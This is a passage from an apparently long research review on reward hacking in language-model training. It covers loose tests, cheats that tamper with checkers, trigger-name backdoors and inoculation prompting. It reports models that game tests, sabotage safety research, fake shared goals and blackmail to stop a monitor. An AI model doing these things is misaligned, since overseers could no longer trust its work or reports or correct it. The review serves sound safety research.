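The experiment is evidence against a large effect on Verified, but it excludes very little on Pro. On Verified, the differences between matching runs were −0.8, −0.3 and +1.0 points, and a standard 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 points on either side of their average. On Pro, the differences were −1.8, +0.1 and +5.1 points, and the interval runs from about 8 points worse to 10 points better. These intervals are rough because there were only three pairs of runs.

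The held-out scores also can't show whether the model wrote fewer wrong fixes that pass, because the tests in both collections accept some wrong fixes too. Suppose one model solves 45 of 100 tasks and passes the tests on another 15 with wrong fixes, while a second solves 55 and passes the tests on another 5 with wrong fixes. Both would score 60%, although the second is better at programming.

The experiment also left many loopholes open, because the new tests covered about a quarter of the tasks and missed three-quarters of the wrong fixes. The model barely adapted to the new tests. Its reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower with them, but regrading the other model's fixes with the same tests lowered their reward by about as much. By this estimate, training with the new tests raised the pass rate on those tests by only 0.4 points in one run and 1.8 in another.

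Getting a wrong fix past the tests in this study may also be a weaker shortcut than using a leaked answer. When the model trained without the new tests, they would have rejected about 19% of its passing fixes, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. It should have grown if the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests. Many of the wrong fixes were probably ordinary mistakes that the original tests missed.

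Zhang and colleagues cite a contrary result from a concurrent project, Arctic-SWE, which reports that stronger tests improved held-out scores. That project strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks where it had already found them too loose, but trained only one model per condition. Both results could be right if a larger repair has a larger effect.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Removing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes had a clearer benefit. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on Verified and 2.7 higher on Pro than models trained on a set of original tasks matched for size and difficulty. Averaged over the two collections, each of the three runs on audited tasks gained more than any of the three on original tasks. Chance alone would produce that ordering one time in twenty.

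Tests that are too strict can create a shortcut. In one task, the bug report asked for a warning message but didn't specify the wording, while the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence passed. Training then favoured reproducing that sentence over doing what the report asked.

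A simple filter that dropped the original tasks the starting model never solved didn't remove the harmful ones, which were the tasks the model sometimes solved. Of the dropped tasks, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, but the model would have learned almost nothing from them anyway, because every advantage is zero when every attempt at a task fails. Among the three training sets without new tests, the filtered set led to the highest training reward, but models trained on it did no better on average than models trained on the original tasks.

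### How a model behaves after training without loopholes

Closing loopholes may also affect behaviour outside programming. Earlier research found that models that learn to reward hack on coding tasks can become misaligned more broadly, for example by sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this in *Shallow Beliefs*, using a patched environment as a control.

The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its instructions hinted at both loopholes. Another version of the environment closed the loopholes. They then scored each model on ten measures of misalignment, such as deceiving users or framing a colleague for a violation of financial rules.

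By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt, and their misalignment scores rose. Models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, also kept misalignment low, but those models still hacked.

A harder test started with a model already trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful. The documents alone sharply raised its score on one measure, which involved blackmail to stop a monitoring system. On the other nine measures, its average score was 0.298 before reinforcement learning, 0.334 after training in the patched environment and 0.432 after learning to hack. Closing the loopholes therefore cut the increase from 0.134 to 0.036, even in a model that described hacking favourably.

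This result comes from one model and one environment, with four or five runs per condition. The control is less informative if the patched version kept the incorrect tests. Correct solutions would then still fail, few attempts would earn any reward, and the model would have had little to learn from. In that case, the experiment would show that a model doesn't become misaligned when it fails to learn hacking, but not how it behaves after learning to solve the problems properly.

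## Can a cleaned training set still teach the shortcut?

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions. They usually clean this set by keeping only the solutions that pass the tests, which also keeps any that passed by cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm these cheating solutions can do.

### Cheats that pass the filter

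Countdown-Code uses an arithmetic game. A model gets some numbers and a target, and has to reach the target using each number exactly once. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, one answer is (5 − 2) × 7 + 3. The model works in two files, one with the problem and its answer and one with the code that checks the answer, and it can edit both. There are two rewards:

proxy reward = 1 if the check passes, otherwise 0

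true reward = 1 if the answer solves the original problem, otherwise 0

A solution is a cheat if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, which means the model has tampered with the problem or the check. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy reward, and the researchers use the true reward only to count cheats.

Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed the check, of which about 1.2%, or roughly 190, were cheats. Cheats pass the check by definition, so this filter removes only failures and slightly raises the share of cheats.

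The researchers fine-tuned models on these solutions and then gave them reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems. None of the models in this table had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone:

| Model | Cheating after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Peaked at 80–90% in training, 96.3% in the final test |
| Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 80–90% in training |
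| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B | Below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Near zero throughout |

As the first two models cheated more, they also solved fewer problems honestly. The kind of cheating suggests that it came from the leftover examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always tampered with the check, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of two models that learned to cheat without any fine-tuning, always changed the problem instead.

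The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The researchers used another model to identify cheats among the solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of cheats rose from 3% before any training to 38% at the end. Most of these cheats exploited the visible tests and left the checking code alone, so the model had learned something broader than one trick.

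To find out how much contamination matters, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of exactly 2,000 solutions and replaced some of the honest ones with cheats. These are the approximate rates of cheating that three smaller models reached in reinforcement learning:

| Model | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

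The share of cheats in the training set seems to matter more than their number. When 5% of the examples were cheats, 100 in total, Llama-3.2-3B learned to cheat about 80% of the time. With about 190 cheats in a larger set, it stayed below 20%. But the larger set also gave it far more training on honest solutions, so the comparison is not exact.

All these experiments test incomplete removal, because the loophole stayed open during reinforcement learning and cheating still earned full reward. A few harmful examples did little harm to the graph networks in an earlier section, but here each successful cheat led to more cheating. Khalifa and colleagues also tried deleting every cheat before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model then hardly cheated, even with the loophole open, and solved about 78% of the problems without cheating, more than with any other remedy they tried.

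Thorough cleaning worked for this model. It may not work for the two models that found the loophole without any examples, and for those developers would need to fix the environment. Cleaning also requires a way to check the true reward, which is easy for arithmetic but not for most tasks that developers care about.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Deleting every cheating solution may not be enough if the honest ones came from a model told to cheat. In 2025, researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems where one of the visible tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to treat the case specially, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions. They then sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked them with a language model and by hand. This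 left 146 solutions, each with the reasoning the model had written first.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, the model cheated less on new problems of the same kind. When they deleted the instruction, the model cheated more than before training, although it had trained only on honest solutions.

The researchers think training reinforced the reasoning along with the answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one text, it considered a workaround for the wrong tests before writing correct code. If the prompt asks the model to pass the tests by any means, such thoughts are a response to the prompt. Without that request, the model learns to think about passing tests whenever it gets a coding problem, and it sometimes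 acts on the thought.

The same 146 solutions also increased cheating in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated at high rates before training. Those two models probably already considered cheating often and had more to learn about rejecting it. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it.

The results on other models also help to rule out subliminal learning as the only explanation. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, usually when both started from the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it cheated at computer chess, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy tried to cheat in 58.3% of games,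 compared with 10.9% for the original. A search for cheating in the lists would have found nothing. However, the copy learned from the altered model's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Subliminal learning may also have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, the model in which the effect was strongest.

Other researchers asked the original team to test the proposed cause by training on the code alone, without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the reasoning could not be the whole explanation. The team agreed that this test would be valuable but did not report running it. They had studied one kind of coding task with a very small dataset, and they think this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Still, their experiment shows that checking only the final answers in a dataset can miss part of what a model learns from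 it.

### Clean data that strengthens a hidden behaviour

Adding clean examples can also backfire if the bad ones remain. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed this most simply with handwritten digits. The researchers took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to one corner of each and labelled them all 7. The training set also had correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. They then tested whether a patch would make the network classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7.

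It did so for only 9.8% of the test images. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%. Test images without the patch were almost never a problem. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the increase did not come from having more data.

In the original set, the patch and the shape of a digit from 0 to 4 predicted the wrong label equally well. The clean images made the shape useless for predicting a 7 and left the patch as the only reliable cue. Balancing the car images for only one of their two shortcuts had a similar effect.

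Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models, using the user name "Michael" as the trigger:

| Training examples for Michael | Behaviour tested | Without clean examples | With clean examples for other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists from a model told to speak German | Answers Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 requests answered with obsolete bird names | Answers Michael like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |

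They explain the effect with a regression model that prefers small weights. Here, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out in an ordinary conversation is

1 / (1 + *c*/P + *c*/(*a* + *q*N))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller, since the task takes up most of each example and the trigger is only a name.

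With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a share of 0.03. If *q* = 1, adding 5,000 clean examples raises the share to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. If the clean data are unrelated to the task, *q* = 0 and the share stays at 0.03.

The formula doesn't explain every result. One model learned to answer Michael in German once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples, even without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and their language experiments used only two small models.

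The finding is a reason to avoid diluting bad data, but not a reason to avoid deleting it. The effect also makes auditing harder, because someone who trains a model on the suspicious examples alone may see almost no effect and decide they are safe to include. Removing the feature that sets the bad examples apart can help. When the researchers took the names out of all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

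### Leaving the cheats in and changing the instructions

In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, deleting an instruction to cheat from honest examples led to more cheating. With inoculation prompting, developers instead leave the bad examples in the training data and add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. They omit the instruction when people use the model.

This probably works because the instruction already makes the bad behaviour likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. As in the parity task, an example pushes less on a model that already gives its answer a high probability. Suppose a model would cheat with a probability of 0.1 under an ordinary prompt and 0.8 when asked to. The strength of the push from a cheating example is one minus that probability, or 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

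Experiments by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, support this account. The more an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. (In the fifth, the model did not follow the instructions before training, so the researchers could not make the comparison.)

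In one of their experiments, they trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and the others always scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Similar instructions about food or shoe size worked much worse. The shortcut still held throughout the training data, so this method is an alternative to balancing the data, at least when the designers can describe the shortcut.

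In another experiment, every training example was a program written to pass only the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still wrote more correct programs after training than before. It had probably learned from the examples to follow instructions and write valid code without learning to cheat.

### Inoculation against wider misalignment

The best-known use of inoculation prompting is by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who trained models in the company's own coding environments for reinforcement learning. Models that learned to reward hack also pretended to share their developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

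The inoculated models still cheated in training. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the instruction breaks an association, learned from ordinary text, between cheating and other bad behaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that preventing the cheating altogether also worked.

Attempts to reproduce the benefit have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny reproduced it in their own environment, while Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit. But few of their models' answers were misaligned in the first place and their error bars were wide, so they agree that their result is only weak evidence against the benefit.

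The permission also seems to work better as an instruction than as a general belief. The invented documents in Jose and Stastny's study made models approve of reward hacking but did not protect them from misalignment. After learning to hack, these models scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, depending on the run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt.

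### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model may keep the bad behaviour and show it only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a few examples that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many harmless ones. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when asked about its name in the same format as those examples. With inoculation, it almost never did so under an ordinary prompt, but did so nearly every time under the inoculation prompt. Some versions also did so under prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt, including one that told the model never to adopt an unexpected character.

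The problem is smaller when a model learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers, and then asked it unrelated questions with the same prompt. It gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when it had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped in another model. This may be why inoculation worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models reasoned in writing and learned from their own attempts. When they instead added the instruction to stored attempts and fine-tuned a model on those, it did not prevent wider misalignment.

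Clean data can strengthen the hidden behaviour here too. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt. With that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, close to the 4.3% for the model before this training. They then replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones that had an ordinary prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one, because the clean examples had made the inoculation prompt a more reliable sign of when to cheat.

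Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come from using different prompts in training and testing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) reports that adding an unrelated sentence to the training prompts, such as a fact about Venus, sometimes made a model show less of what it had learned when it was tested without that sentence. Inoculation prompts could suppress wanted behaviour in the same way. Using thousands of different wordings often restored the wanted behaviour, but usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour too. The difference in prompts can't explain the whole effect, because *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that inoculation prompts reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did.

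Developers also need to know which behaviour to ask for, because Wichers and colleagues got their best results with instructions that described it exactly. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In a maths task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced flattery, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general instructions have worked well in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts, so the need for detail may mostly affect fine-tuning on existing examples.

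Finally, as with repaired environments, less cheating doesn't guarantee better work on the task. In Countdown-Code, two inoculated models cheated almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. But the number of problems Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved honestly fell early in training and only partly recovered. A model that cheats on nearly every training problem gets little practice at arithmetic, and it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward by cheating. Deducting part of the reward for each detected cheat and deleting the cheats before fine-tuning both preserved honest performance better than inoculation did.

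*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a similar gap in models that agree with users' false claims. A good answer has to reject the false claim and give the correct one. Inoculated models rarely did both on a set of maths questions designed to prevent shortcuts.
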